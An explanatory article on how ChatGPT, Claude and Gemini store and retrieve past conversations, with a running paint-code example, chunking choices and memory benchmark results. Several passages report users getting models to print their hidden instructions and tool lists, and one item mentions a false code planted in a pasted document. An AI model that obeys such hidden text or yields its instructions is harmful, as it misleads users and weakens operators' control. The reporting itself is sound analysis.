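# How chat assistants retrieve past conversations: embeddings, search and the ways recall fails

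## What a chat assistant has in place of memory

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program built around a large language model. The model takes in text and produces a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The rest of the program stores and displays conversations and assembles the text that the model receives. The model itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Assistants can now refer to things a user told them months earlier, which people call memory, because the program saves some text and includes part of it in the model's input before the model answers. Whether the assistant seems to remember depends on what the program saved and whether it finds the right piece in time.

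### Fixed weights, changing text

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Once training stops, responding to a user's message does not change them. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, explain why operators seldom update a model already in use: retraining needs expensive infrastructure, it can damage the model's existing abilities, and every new version needs another round of evaluation and safety checks. In a public chat service, all users also share the same weights, so a fact about one person's hallway should not be stored in them.

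Some conversations are used in training. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left a setting for this on. But this training produces a different model later, and that model is unlikely to recite a paint code from a single chat. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) says people commonly believe, mistakenly, that an assistant remembers whatever a user tells it, though newer products have brought this belief closer to the truth.

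A reply depends on what training stored in the model's weights and on the text the model can read at that moment, which is called the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines it as "all the text a language model can reference when generating a response". The window has a limit, and the response itself counts towards it, along with the product's standing instructions, attached documents, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and every earlier message in the conversation.

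The program must send those earlier messages again with each request, because OpenAI's guide for developers describes requests to a model as "independent and stateless". In the guide's example, a knock-knock joke, the program sends the opening lines along with the latest one so that the model can continue the joke. Developers can let OpenAI's servers do the resending, but OpenAI still bills them for all the earlier tokens. When a conversation grows too long for the window, the program may ask the model for a summary and continue from that. This step, called compaction, can leave the model without details from earlier in the same conversation, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* warns.

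Models can still do much of what people mean by learning if they can save text outside their weights. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that develops such a memory store, had models with fixed weights deal with simulated bank customers. After each attempt, the model wrote a short rule into the store, which it could search the next time. With corrections after failed attempts, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from about 25% to 40%. The researchers then swapped the stores that Claude and another model, Mistral Large, had built, and both models did better than they had with no store, because what each had learned was in written rules that the other could read.

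The memory features that OpenAI and Anthropic describe for their assistants work with text, but memory can also be stored as numbers. Jeong (2026), in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs*, attached a bank of numbers to a small model with fixed weights and trained only the connecting parts. This was a pilot study on a single model.

### A paint code among 1,200 conversations

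A hypothetical user has had 1,200 conversations with an assistant, and the program has divided them into about 20,000 passages. In March the user and the assistant chose W-104 paint for the hallway. In May, in a chat about a sofa, the user mentioned having switched to W-140. In November the user opens a new conversation and asks, "What was that paint we picked for the hall?"

The right answer is W-140, preferably with a mention that they chose W-104 together in March and the user had switched by May. The history is worth mentioning because "we picked", read strictly, refers to the March choice. An answer that gives only W-104 could lead the user to buy paint that does not match the wall.

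Training cannot have supplied either fact, so the answer has to come from text that the program places in the context window. This text can be a profile, a saved memory or a passage from an old conversation.

### Profiles, saved memories and retrieved passages

A profile is a summary or list of facts about the user that a model writes from past conversations. The program supplies it without searching for the particular question, typically at the start of every new conversation. Willison encountered one after asking ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", where Willison lives, though the request had not mentioned it. When Willison got ChatGPT to print the profile, it contained several paragraphs on programming, energy use, cooking and pelicans. Such a profile suits recurring themes. The invented user's profile might well mention that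 they are redecorating but would probably leave out the paint code.

A saved memory is a short, separate note that the user asked for or the assistant chose to write. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on a Tuesday and Claude writes it down. On Thursday, the program inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message. A note can hold an exact code such as W-104, but only if someone asked for it to be saved or the assistant happened to write it down. A note from March would still contain W-104 until a person or process replaced it, even if the code had since changed.

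Retrieval means finding passages in stored conversations, often in their word-for-word transcripts, and placing them in the context window before the model answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* uses that term for Claude's search of past chats. The user sees the search on the screen as a tool call, a step in which the model hands a task to another program. A search of transcripts can find a remark that nobody thought worth noting at the time, such as, very likely, the switch to W-140, mentioned in passing in a chat about a sofa.

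Product names are not a reliable way to tell these apart. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* distinguished "saved memories" from "chat history" in April 2025. Willison first thought the "chat history" feature searched old conversations, but changed that view after another researcher found evidence that ChatGPT received a summary at the start of each chat. The difference matters to a user asking about paint because a summary may have dropped the paint code months ago, while the transcript still has it.

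### Why the program does not paste in everything

The 1,200 conversations are too long to give to the model all at once, which would be the simplest way to let it find the paint. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a test of long-term memory in chat assistants, uses histories of 500 conversations that total about 1.5 million tokens. At that rate, 1,200 conversations make roughly 3.6 million. Anthropic's current models hold up to 1 million tokens, and Claude returns an error if a developer sends a longer prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a limit of 1.05 million for that model. A lighter user's 300 conversations would just about fit, so length does not rule this out for everyone.

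Cost weighs against the plan even where length does not. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives developers a price of $8 per million input tokens, so a single question on top of a full window costs about $8. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million, and OpenAI doubles the rate for prompts above 272,000 tokens, which brings a million-token prompt to about $20. Ten passages from the invented history, at a little under 200 tokens each, would add about a cent and a half at Anthropic's price. (A company running its own model pays for computing time and not the list price, but that also grows with the length of the prompt.)

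Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, an arrangement called prompt caching. On Fable 5.2, repeated text costs $0.20 per million tokens. This helps a user who asks ten questions in one sitting much more than one who returns after a week. Cached text still takes up the same amount of the context window.

A memory system also costs money to run, because it makes its own model calls to extract and organise facts. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) calculated in *Beyond the Context Window* that a store of extracted facts became cheaper than resending a 100,000-token history after about ten questions, though the full history gave more accurate answers on two of their three tests. *Total Recall at What Cost?* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) reports that one memory system in some settings still cost more than the full transcript after 400 turns, so a memory system can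 save money on long histories, but how much depends on its design.

Long prompts also delay the reply, because a model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce the first token. *VPP* (2026) adds that they can occupy the hardware and delay other people's requests. The delay grew roughly in proportion to prompt length on the small Nvidia machines that *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) measured. For longer prompts, *Token Sparse Attention* (2026) reports about 1.5 seconds at 8,000 tokens and 23 to 27 seconds at 128,000. Those times are for a single A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, using methods designed to speed up long prompts. Commercial services spread the work over many newer chips, so their users wait less than these figures suggest, but a full context window is still about eight times longer than the longest prompt in that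 test.

More text can also make the answer worse. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows. The answer to the paint question depends on two remarks among 20,000 passages.

### From storing a conversation to answering from it

Wu and colleagues divide the work of a memory system into indexing, retrieval and reading. A finer division makes it easier to say where a failure began. In a product that searches past conversations by meaning, the work runs roughly like this:

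1. The program stores the transcript of each conversation, with its date.
2. It cuts the transcript into passages. A passage is the unit that a search returns, and it can be one message, an exchange, a whole conversation or a fact that a model has extracted.
3. A separate trained model gives each passage an embedding: a list of numbers, or vector, chosen so that texts of related meaning lie close together.
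4. The program puts the embeddings, the words or both into an index, a data structure that it can search quickly.
5. When a new message arrives, the model or a rule in the program decides whether to search at all. OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response.
6. The model or the program writes a query. "That paint we picked for the hall" might become "hallway paint colour".
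7. The program searches the index. Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored vectors closest to the query's vector, either exactly or by a faster method that may miss some. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query, usually with a formula called BM25. The program keeps a fixed number k of the best-ranked passages, the top-k.
8. It inserts those passages into the context window, next to the question and any profile or saved memories.
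9. The model answers from what is now in the window. If the answer is not there it should abstain, which means saying that the stored conversations do not contain it.
10. The program updates its store with the new conversation, and revises or removes what the user has changed or deleted.

An evidence passage contains information the model needs to answer the question. Recall@k measures how well the search did, as the share of evidence passages that appear in the top k results. The paint question has two evidence passages, one from March and one from May. If only one of them is in the top ten, recall@10 is 0.5 whichever one it is, but the effect on the user differs. A user whose search missed the May passage buys the wrong paint, while missing the March passage only leaves out the history behind the right code.

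A fault at any of these steps reaches the user as an ordinary-looking reply. In November the assistant might go wrong in any of these ways:

- It answers "W-104", because the search missed the sofa chat or the model followed the older passage.
- It replies that the user never mentioned a hall paint, because no search took place or both passages ranked too low.
- It denies being able to look at past conversations, although the user has that feature switched on.
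- It names the bedroom colour, from a passage close in meaning to the question but about another room.
- It gives "W-114", a code that appears in no conversation, when it should have abstained.
- It repeats a code from a chat that the user deleted, because a profile or saved memory still held a copy.
- It gives a false code that someone hid in a document the user once pasted into a chat.
- It answers "W-140" correctly, then keeps bringing up the hall paint in replies about other things.

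## What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store, and how they look it up

In mid-2025 ChatGPT kept a written profile of each user but apparently could not search old conversations, while Claude could search them but kept no profile. As of late 2026 both products do both, so either could answer the question about the hallway paint in two ways. The paint code may already be in the text the program supplies, or a search may find the old chat.

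Public evidence about how this works varies a lot in quality. OpenAI and Anthropic publish announcements and help pages that reliably describe which features exist, who gets them and what each setting does, but they explain little about the mechanism. Some users have got the models to print the instructions and personal data that the program gives them. These printouts reveal far more than the help pages, although some of the output may be made up. Everything else is a guess based on how the assistants behave. The products change so quickly that a good test can be out of date within months.

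### ChatGPT in late 2026

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions (standing directions the user enters in settings). OpenAI says these sources vary by plan and region. In June 2026 the company began moving accounts to what it calls improved memory, in which a background process reads past chats and keeps rewriting a summary of the user. Users can switch back to the older design, a list of separate notes, where their account offers the choice.

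*Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the new design, says the aim is to "always provide the freshest, most relevant context". It does not specify whether the model receives all of this memory at the start of every chat or only the part that looks relevant. If the model receives only part of it, the model could answer without seeing W-140 even if the memory contains it.

ChatGPT users can open a page called the memory summary, but a detail missing from that page, such as a paint code, may still be in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI describes the page as a high-level view that may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or drawn from sources the page does not list individually.

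OpenAI says there is no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference through chat history, yet in June it doubled "memory capacity" for paying users. Both can be true if ChatGPT can consult any number of old chats but the text it distils from them has a maximum length. OpenAI does not say what unit it measures capacity in.

ChatGPT also searches past chats. The May 2026 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describes it as faster at "searching past conversations", which is about the clearest confirmation the company has given. Since April 2026, ChatGPT has also had "Fast answers", which respond to common factual questions, such as a request to see the Seven Wonders of the World, without using past chats or memory. The paint question should not trigger one because it needs a personal answer. Users can turn the feature off.

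When a reply has used personal context, a Sources button may appear below it. The button opens a panel that can list a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction, a file or an email. The user can open a source or, in some cases, mark it as not relevant. OpenAI warns that the panel may not show everything that shaped the reply. Shared links to the conversation don't include the sources. In the paint case, if ChatGPT replies "W-104" and links to a chat from March, the user can at least see how old the information is and wonder whether anything has changed since.

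Users can also search their history from the sidebar. In July 2026, OpenAI extended that search to cover chats, projects, images and documents in one place. Someone who remembers discussing the sofa can look for that chat and read it without relying on the model.

### From saved notes to a profile

OpenAI began testing saved memories with a small group in February 2024 and opened them to most Plus subscribers that April. ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation, and it relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to "remember" a trip to Singapore. OpenAI now compares the experience to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The notes also went out of date. For example, a note about a trip planned for July would still describe it as upcoming after July had passed.

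They could also fill up. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced automatic management, which keeps some notes "top of mind" and moves others to the background, based partly on how recent a detail is and how often the user talks about the topic. A paint code mentioned once in March is therefore unlikely to stay top of mind, but the user can raise its priority manually.

The larger change had come in April 2025, when ChatGPT started using past chats that users hadn't asked it to remember. OpenAI presented this as referencing chat history until the June 2026 announcement, which described the mechanism as the first version of "dreaming", a background process that reads conversations and writes memories from them. The feature reached Europe in May 2025, off by default, and free users got a version in June 2025 that referred to their recent conversations.

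With little official explanation at the time, outsiders investigated. The most detailed account is Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a May 2025 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger asked ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o3 model, to print the text that preceded the conversation, and compared the results from two accounts. Six sections dealt with the user:

- The saved memories, each with a date.
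- Notes on how the user likes replies, such as a preference for structured formats. The main account had 15 of these.
- Eight summaries of topics from past conversations, some going back to 2023.
- About a dozen facts about the user, including name, city, profession and a published book.
- Roughly the 40 most recent conversations, each with a time, a title of a few words and every message the user had typed.
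- Technical details, among them the age of the account, average message length, screen size and whether the user had dark mode on.

Many of the entries carried a confidence label, which was always "high". A second account, little used until a few weeks earlier, had no topic summaries, and its section of personal facts contained only "Nothing yet." This fits a process that runs from time to time over accumulated chats, as OpenAI later described.

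The list of recent conversations left out ChatGPT's own replies. Willison (2025), in *Claude Memory*, found this reassuring because a user whose model goes wrong while helping with code can start a new chat without carrying over its bad reasoning. But the omission can lose information needed for other questions. If the assistant suggested W-104 in March and the user replied "yes, that one", the list would keep the reply and lose the code. It would include the later switch to W-140, because the user typed it, but only until newer chats pushed it out. At one conversation a day, 40 conversations cover less than six weeks, and the sofa chat took place in May.

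### Three questions about old chats

Rehberger had expected the new feature to use some kind of search, either by keyword or through a vector database (an index of embeddings). To check, Rehberger asked ChatGPT about three very specific subjects, each from a one-off conversation about a year old. ChatGPT did not recall any of them. Embrace The Red concludes that ChatGPT could not search the user's past conversations at that time.

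Three failed questions are weak evidence that ChatGPT had no conversation search, because a search could have missed all three chats or the program might not have run it. But the printout also listed the model's seven tools, which included ones for writing saved memories, the web and images, and none was for searching conversations. The program could still have searched without involving the model, and the printout was not fully reliable, since it mentioned "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. Even so, the missing tool and the failed questions both suggest that there was no search, and Rehberger was probably right about the ChatGPT of May 2025.

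On 15 January 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could "more reliably find specific details" from past chats when asked, and that any past chat used in an answer would appear as a source. The update went to Plus and Pro subscribers who had chat history switched on.

A journalist tested ChatGPT's memory update on the day it came out. According to TechRadar's *After today's big memory upgrade, ChatGPT can now remember conversations* (2026), ChatGPT had usually answered questions about last year's chats by saying it couldn't see the full history. After the update, the journalist asked, "What was I asking you a year ago?" ChatGPT briefly displayed a "remembering" message, then gave a detailed account of conversations about the films of Nicolas Winding Refn, with links to the original chats.

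This shows that ChatGPT could now retrieve year-old conversations, which Rehberger had tried and failed to get it to do. But this request was easier than the one about paint, because almost any chat from the right month would have answered it, whereas the paint question requires the search to find two particular remarks. The journalist also had no list of what ChatGPT had missed.

### What "dreaming" does, and how OpenAI scored it

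The June 2026 version of dreaming replaced the visible list of notes as ChatGPT's main memory. Earlier versions only supplemented the list because, OpenAI says, dreaming had never been good enough to work on its own. The company also cut the computing needed to run dreaming for free users to about a fifth of its previous level, which made a wider release feasible.

The process revises memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over, and a later request for takeaway food brings up restaurants near the user's home in California rather than in Singapore. In the paint example, the process would ideally read the sofa chat in May and replace W-104 with W-140, but it could do this only if it had kept the code.

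OpenAI compared three generations of memory, as Plus and Pro users had them, on three tests:

| Test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first version of dreaming | 2026: new version of dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Press reports reproduce the figures from OpenAI's charts. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* agree on all the 2026 scores and together supply every other number except the 9.4% for 2024. That figure is less reliable because it comes from a weaker source, AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*.

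The test of facts uses prompts whose answers depend on something the user said earlier. In OpenAI's example, someone asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and a good answer recommends a flash trigger that fits the Sony camera, housing and strobes they discussed earlier. In the test of preferences, a vegetarian asks for meal ideas without mentioning their diet, and the reply should leave out meat. The test of staying current uses questions like the one about takeaway food, where the right answer depends on what has happened since the last chat.

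Between 2025 and 2026, the success rate rose by about 23 percentage points on prompts about staying current, 16 on prompts about preferences and 15 on prompts about facts. A quarter of the prompts about staying current still failed, as did roughly one in six of the prompts about facts.

These results don't show how likely ChatGPT is to name the right paint. A summary tends to keep recurring themes like a photographer's equipment, and the paint code isn't one. OpenAI does not report how old the facts in its test were, how often users had mentioned them or how many prompts it used. It also does not say whether the same model answered in all three columns, so some of the gain may come from better models rather than better memory. The scores are good evidence that the newer product as a whole handles recurring personal details better than the old one, but weak evidence about how well it finds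 a single remark.

Some users preferred the old list. In *Dreaming V3 Sacrifices Real Personalization for Compute Savings*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a Pro subscriber described it as a notebook in which every entry was visible and editable, and objected that the system now decides what is important and gets it wrong. Glasp's *Your AI Is Dreaming About You* makes a similar complaint, that recall improved while the record became harder to inspect. The option to return to the old list partly addresses these complaints, but users who take it give up the design that scored better in OpenAI's tests. That could be a sensible trade for someone with a few exact facts to keep, such as a paint code.

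### Claude: from search alone to search and topics

When Willison wrote about Claude in September 2025, it started each conversation without any profile and could look up old chats if the user asked. He was following up work by Shlok Khemani, who had been reverse-engineering the memory features of several assistants. To check Khemani's account, Willison asked Claude to print the names and descriptions of its tools.

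Two of them, conversation_search and recent_chats, dealt with past chats. conversation_search looked through earlier conversations for relevant information, while recent_chats fetched conversations in order of time and could restrict them to those before or after a given date. The first suits a question like "What was that paint we picked for the hall?" The second suits "What were we working on last week?", because that question contains almost no useful search terms.

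This too is text that a user extracted from a model. It deserves more confidence than most such text because users can see Claude's searches on the screen. The tools' exact names and options may have changed since.

The day before Willison's post, Anthropic had announced a memory summary for Team and Enterprise customers that looked much more like OpenAI's approach. Anthropic says this older system summarises the user's chats, combines them into an overview every 24 hours and adds it to every new conversation outside a project. A remark made in the morning might therefore be missing from a chat that afternoon, unless the user had told Claude directly to remember it. Anthropic still documents this version for Enterprise customers who have not moved to the new one.

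The replacement, introduced in 2026, saves separate topics during the conversation. In Anthropic's example, a user mentions that a deadline has moved, and the new date is already available in the next conversation. Users can also tell Claude to remember something. Anthropic expected that the switch might lose some details, so it let users export the old memory until 9 September 2026 and paste back anything that seemed to be missing.

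Under the new design, the model could update a topic about the invented user's flat to record the code W-140 during the sofa conversation in May. It would have to notice that a passing remark changed an older fact and judge the change worth saving. Otherwise, the topic might still contain W-104, or no code at all, and the answer would depend on search.

Memory is on by default for free accounts, but only the paid plans (Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise) include chat search. A free user whose paint code was never saved in a topic has to find the chat by hand.

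Claude's settings page shows every topic, and the user can read, edit or delete each one. This makes Claude's memory easier to inspect than ChatGPT's, whose summary page is admittedly incomplete. When Claude draws on an old conversation, it cites and links to the chat.

By default, Claude does not save sensitive matters such as health, ethnicity, religion or politics in memory, though users can choose to include them from then on. It never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request. Anthropic lists these limits for memory but not for chat search, so a paying user may still be able to find an old conversation about a medical appointment by asking Claude to search for it.

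### Gemini

In February 2025, Google began letting paying Gemini subscribers ask about past chats. That August, Gemini began using past chats to personalise replies by default in some countries. OpenAI and Anthropic have both replaced their memory designs since then, so Google's 2025 announcements may no longer describe what Gemini supplies or searches in late 2026.

### Project boundaries and chats left out of memory

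ChatGPT and Claude both let users group related chats and files into projects, and a project can limit what the assistant recalls. Claude always applies this limit. Each search covers either all the chats outside projects or the chats within one project, and each project has its own memory.

ChatGPT users can choose project-only memory, which lets chats in a project use one another but nothing from outside, and prevents outside chats from using anything in the project. When OpenAI introduced this option in August 2025, users could select it only when creating a project. Since August 2026 they can change the setting later, although the change may take a few hours. Shared projects always use project-only memory.

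These boundaries are useful for keeping a client's business out of other work, but they can also separate related conversations. Suppose the March conversation about paint belonged to a project called "Flat renovation" and the sofa chat did not. If the user asks Claude from inside the project, the search can find only the March chat, so Claude may name the wrong paint, W-104, with a correct citation to a real conversation. If the user asks from outside, Claude can find W-140 but not the earlier choice. The search works as designed in both cases.

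Some chats never enter memory. Claude's incognito chats do not appear in the user's history, and Claude cannot search them later. ChatGPT's temporary chats do not create memories either, though since August 2026 users can let them read existing ones. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular chat. In October 2026 OpenAI added PIN-protected locked chats. These can use the regular memory, but OpenAI says messages sent while a chat is locked do not personalise other chats, so a paint code chosen in a locked chat would be missing from an ordinary one.

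Enterprise customers who manage their own encryption keys cannot search past chats with Claude, because the content of those chats is encrypted.

### What the companies do not disclose

In their help pages and announcements for these features, OpenAI and Anthropic don't confirm that the search uses embeddings. They also don't specify an embedding model, passage length, index type or number of results returned. Anthropic calls Claude's search retrieval-augmented generation, but that term also covers systems that find text by keyword.

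A source link opens a whole conversation, so it doesn't show what text the model received. The program may have given the model one message, a few exchanges or a summary. If ChatGPT links to the sofa chat but answers "W-104", the user cannot tell whether the model failed to use the remark about W-140 or received a different part of the chat.

Claims about how these two products split, embed and rank conversations are guesswork for now. Combining embeddings with keyword search is common practice, so it is reasonable to guess that both companies do it, but Rehberger's starting assumption was also reasonable and the evidence went against it. Evidence on these steps has to come from published research and from systems whose designers describe them.

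| Product | Supplied without a search | What a search can cover | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, improved memory | Custom instructions and some or all of the memory written in the background | Past chats when they seem likely to help; on some plans, files and connected apps | A partial memory summary; Sources under some replies, possibly incomplete |
| ChatGPT, older saved memories | Custom instructions and saved notes, at least those with the highest priority | Past chats, if the user has left chat history on | The full list of notes; Sources under some replies |
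| Claude, current memory | Saved topics, though Anthropic does not say whether all of them | Past chats on paid plans, either outside projects or within one project | Every topic; each search as a tool call; links to the chats cited |
| Claude, older Enterprise memory | A summary that a process updates every 24 hours | The same as for current memory | The summary; each search as a tool call; links to the chats cited |

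## Cutting conversations into passages and choosing what to store

Before a search can find the remark about W-140, developers have to decide how much of the sofa chat to store as one passage, and whether to store the user's own words or a model's restatement of them. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their choices, but researchers have tested the main options on public sets of long chat histories. Most results favour short passages in the original words, though rewritten facts work better for a few kinds of question.

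### Where to cut the sofa chat

Suppose the sofa chat has thirty messages about fabric, legs and delivery dates. Halfway through, the assistant asks whether the hall walls are still W-104. The user replies, "No, we switched to the other one, W-140. Does it come in linen?"

If the program stores each message as its own passage, this one will contain the right code but neither "hall" nor "paint", so W-140 could be the code for a sofa. A search for "hallway paint colour" may rank the message below dozens of others that discuss paint. Even if the model received it, it would lack the context to identify "the other one".

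An exchange, meaning a user's message and the assistant's reply to it, usually supplies more context. Here it leaves out the context that is needed, because the assistant mentioned the hall walls before the user's message. The program can avoid this by letting neighbouring passages overlap, though this means storing some text twice.

Storing the whole conversation as one passage keeps the question and the answer together, but the passage is mostly about sofas. One list of numbers has to represent all thirty messages, and a single remark about paint hardly affects it. *Back to Basics* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on LoCoMo, a set of ten very long conversations of about 27 sessions each. When each session's score was an average over everything in it, recall@3 fell from about 44% for short sessions to under 30% for long ones.

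A program can also cut where the subject changes. That suits a chat that spends a while on sofas and then a while on paint, but the remark about W-140 lasts one sentence, and no sensible method would make it a separate passage. *Back to Basics* includes SeCom, a system that divides conversations by topic and also compresses the text. Compared with plain search using the same embedding model, SeCom raised recall@3 from 50.0% to 53.0% on LoCoMo and from 45.3% to 51.5% on the longer version of LongMemEval, but made no difference on the shorter version.

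Wu and colleagues, who built LongMemEval, compared retrieving exchanges with retrieving whole conversations, keeping the total amount of retrieved text equal. GPT-4o answered better from exchanges, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did about equally well with either. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tested single messages. On LongMemEval-S, the benchmark's shorter version, the model answered 78.0% of questions correctly from the ten best messages and 63.8% from the ten best exchanges, even though the exchanges contained more than twice as much text.

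The problem with exchanges seems to be finding them. On a second test set, the researchers gave the model the right passages directly, and it scored 77.9% with exchanges and 77.7% with single messages. Exchanges are probably harder to find because the assistant's long reply outweighs the user's short message when the two share an embedding.

Storing only the user's messages takes less space, and it scored 72.0%. It is little help with the 56 of LongMemEval's 500 questions that ask about something the assistant said. A question about the March choice would be of this kind if the code appeared only in the assistant's message.

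### Searching one text and reading another

The program can search short passages, which are easier to match, and then give the model each matching passage with the text around it, which is easier to understand.

*Back to Basics* proposes a method of this kind, which scores each past session by its single best-matching exchange and picks the top three sessions. A model then removes whatever looks irrelevant to the question, and the answering model receives only the rest. On LoCoMo, the scoring rule raised recall@3 from 50.0% to 69.4%, compared with 56.9% for the best rival system. Scoring by several of the best exchanges instead of one made the search worse. On LongMemEval-S, the method scored about the same as that rival, 77.2% to the rival's 78.5%.

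This could help the assistant find the sofa chat. A message such as "we need something narrow for the hall" might match the question well enough to retrieve the whole conversation, including the remark about W-140. The stripping step is riskier because the model doing it could easily discard "we switched to the other one" as talk about sofas. It also delays every answer by one more model call. On LoCoMo, though, stripping cut the text from 2,685 tokens to 1,403 and raised the score GPT-4o gave the answers from 43.4 to 48.8.

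Claude may do something similar. In the blog post *Reverse Engineering Anthropic's Conversational Architecture*, a user reports that Claude's search returned excerpts of 500 to more than 2,000 tokens, each with the title, date and link of the chat. The user infers that Anthropic indexes whole conversations, but a search over single messages that returned the text around each match would look the same to a user.

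Titles and dates are easy to attach to every passage. A title such as "Sofa for the hallway" would supply the word that the user's message lacks. A date shows that the switch to W-140 came after the choice of W-104. Zhou and colleagues put a date in front of every passage they supplied to the model.

Wu and colleagues also used dates to narrow the search. One model listed the dated events in each passage, and another identified the period a question referred to, so the program could search only passages with events from that period. With GPT-4o identifying the period, recall on questions about time improved by an average of 11.3% when the stored passages were exchanges. Llama 3.1 8B often made up a period for questions that had none, which could exclude the right passage. The paint question names no period, so the filter should not exclude any passages.

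A program can also attach extracted facts to the original text. Wu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B pull out facts about the user, then tried several versions of the text to be searched. In every case the answering model, GPT-4o in these figures, read the original exchange:

| Text in the index | Recall@5 | Recall@10 | Correct answers from the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original exchange | 58.2% | 69.2% | 67.0% |
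| Extracted facts only | 53.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| Key phrases only | 28.2% | 39.2% | 48.9% |
| Original with key phrases in front | 47.8% | 63.6% | 65.2% |
| Original with facts in front | 64.4% | 78.4% | 72.0% |
| Original and facts as separate entries | 47.8% | 56.8% | 59.6% |

Facts helped only when they were stored in the same entry as the original text. Storing them as separate entries made results worse, which the researchers suspect was because the index became several times larger.

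The improvement in search is less certain than the table suggests. Another comparison in the same paper, apparently under the same conditions, gives the original text a recall@5 of 66.0% and a recall@10 of 78.4%, which would leave the facts no advantage. But the facts did improve two other search methods, raising recall@5 from 47.2% to 55.4% for BM25 and from 58.9% to 61.2% for an older embedding model. Accuracy also rose with all three answering models, so the technique probably helps, though by less than the headline figures.

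It should help partly because the model is instructed to replace pronouns with names when it extracts facts. "We switched to the other one" could become "The user switched the hallway paint from W-104 to W-140", which matches the November question much better. But in these experiments the extracting model saw only the user's messages, and in the sofa chat the assistant, not the user, mentioned the walls. The model might well write that the user wants a W-140 sofa. Such a mistake may do little more than weaken the match if the program has kept the original text, but it can't be corrected if the program has deleted that text.

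*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) guards against that loss by instructing the model to write a compact summary to accompany the stored text, not replace it. The summary should give events in order and list any conflicts or updates.

### Six rewriting systems against plain search

Many memory systems replace the original conversation, at least in what they search. When Wu and colleagues replaced exchanges with summaries or facts, accuracy fell overall, though facts improved answers to questions that draw on several conversations. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) traced sampled facts through several systems. MemoryOS kept 98.4% of them intact, while Memory-R2 kept 72.6% and lost some or all of the content of the rest.

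An October 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues is the most direct test of whether rewriting is worthwhile. It compares six published systems with search over the raw transcript. All of them used the same mid-sized model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write their stored items and answer questions, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers.

The questions came from LongMemEval-S, with 500 questions and a separate history of roughly 115,000 tokens for each, and from BEAM-100K, with 20 long conversations and 20 questions on each. Raw search returned ten passages. The rewriting systems kept their own search methods and settings:

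| What the program searches | LongMemEval-S | BEAM-100K |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages, newer embedding model | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| Single messages, older embedding model | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| User's messages only, newer embedding model | 72.0% | 55.9% |
| Exchanges, newer embedding model | 63.8% | 53.2% |
| LightMem: facts from the user's messages | 64.0% | 51.5% |
| HyperMem: topics, episodes and facts | 61.8% | 40.1% |
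| Mem0: facts | 57.0% | 42.7% |
| MemoryBank: summaries plus original exchanges | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| A-Mem: linked notes | 47.4% | 33.5% |
| SimpleMem: short facts with details such as dates | 46.4% | 29.0% |
| No search: up to 100,000 tokens of history | 22.2% | 24.4% |

On LongMemEval-S, the best raw search beat the best rewriting system by 14 points, and nearly all of that lead came from the embedding model. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model from 2021, raw search over single messages scored 63.2%, slightly below LightMem. Replacing it with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, released in 2025, raised the score to 78.0% without any change to what was stored. On BEAM-100K, the same replacement made no difference.

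This helps to explain why LightMem's developers reported that it beat raw search. In their tests, which used the older embedding model, LightMem scored 67.3% and raw search 60.8%. The University of Queensland team had checked that claim a few months earlier in *Reproducing LightMem* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). With the older model, they also found LightMem ahead, by 70.7% to 67.3%. A better embedding model raised LightMem's score too, to as much as 75.5%. But when LightMem and raw search used the same search method and each returned ten items, raw search scored higher with most of the eleven methods tested.

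To make the October comparison fairer, Zhou and colleagues gave every system the same answering instructions and tried eight search methods with eight limits on the retrieved text. Raw search remained the strongest overall, but with the newer embedding model and 1,000 tokens of retrieved text, its lead on LongMemEval-S shrank to 4.2 points (73.2% against 69.0%). So most of the 14-point gap reflects how the systems searched and how much text they retrieved. Rewriting itself probably lowered the score by a few points on this test.

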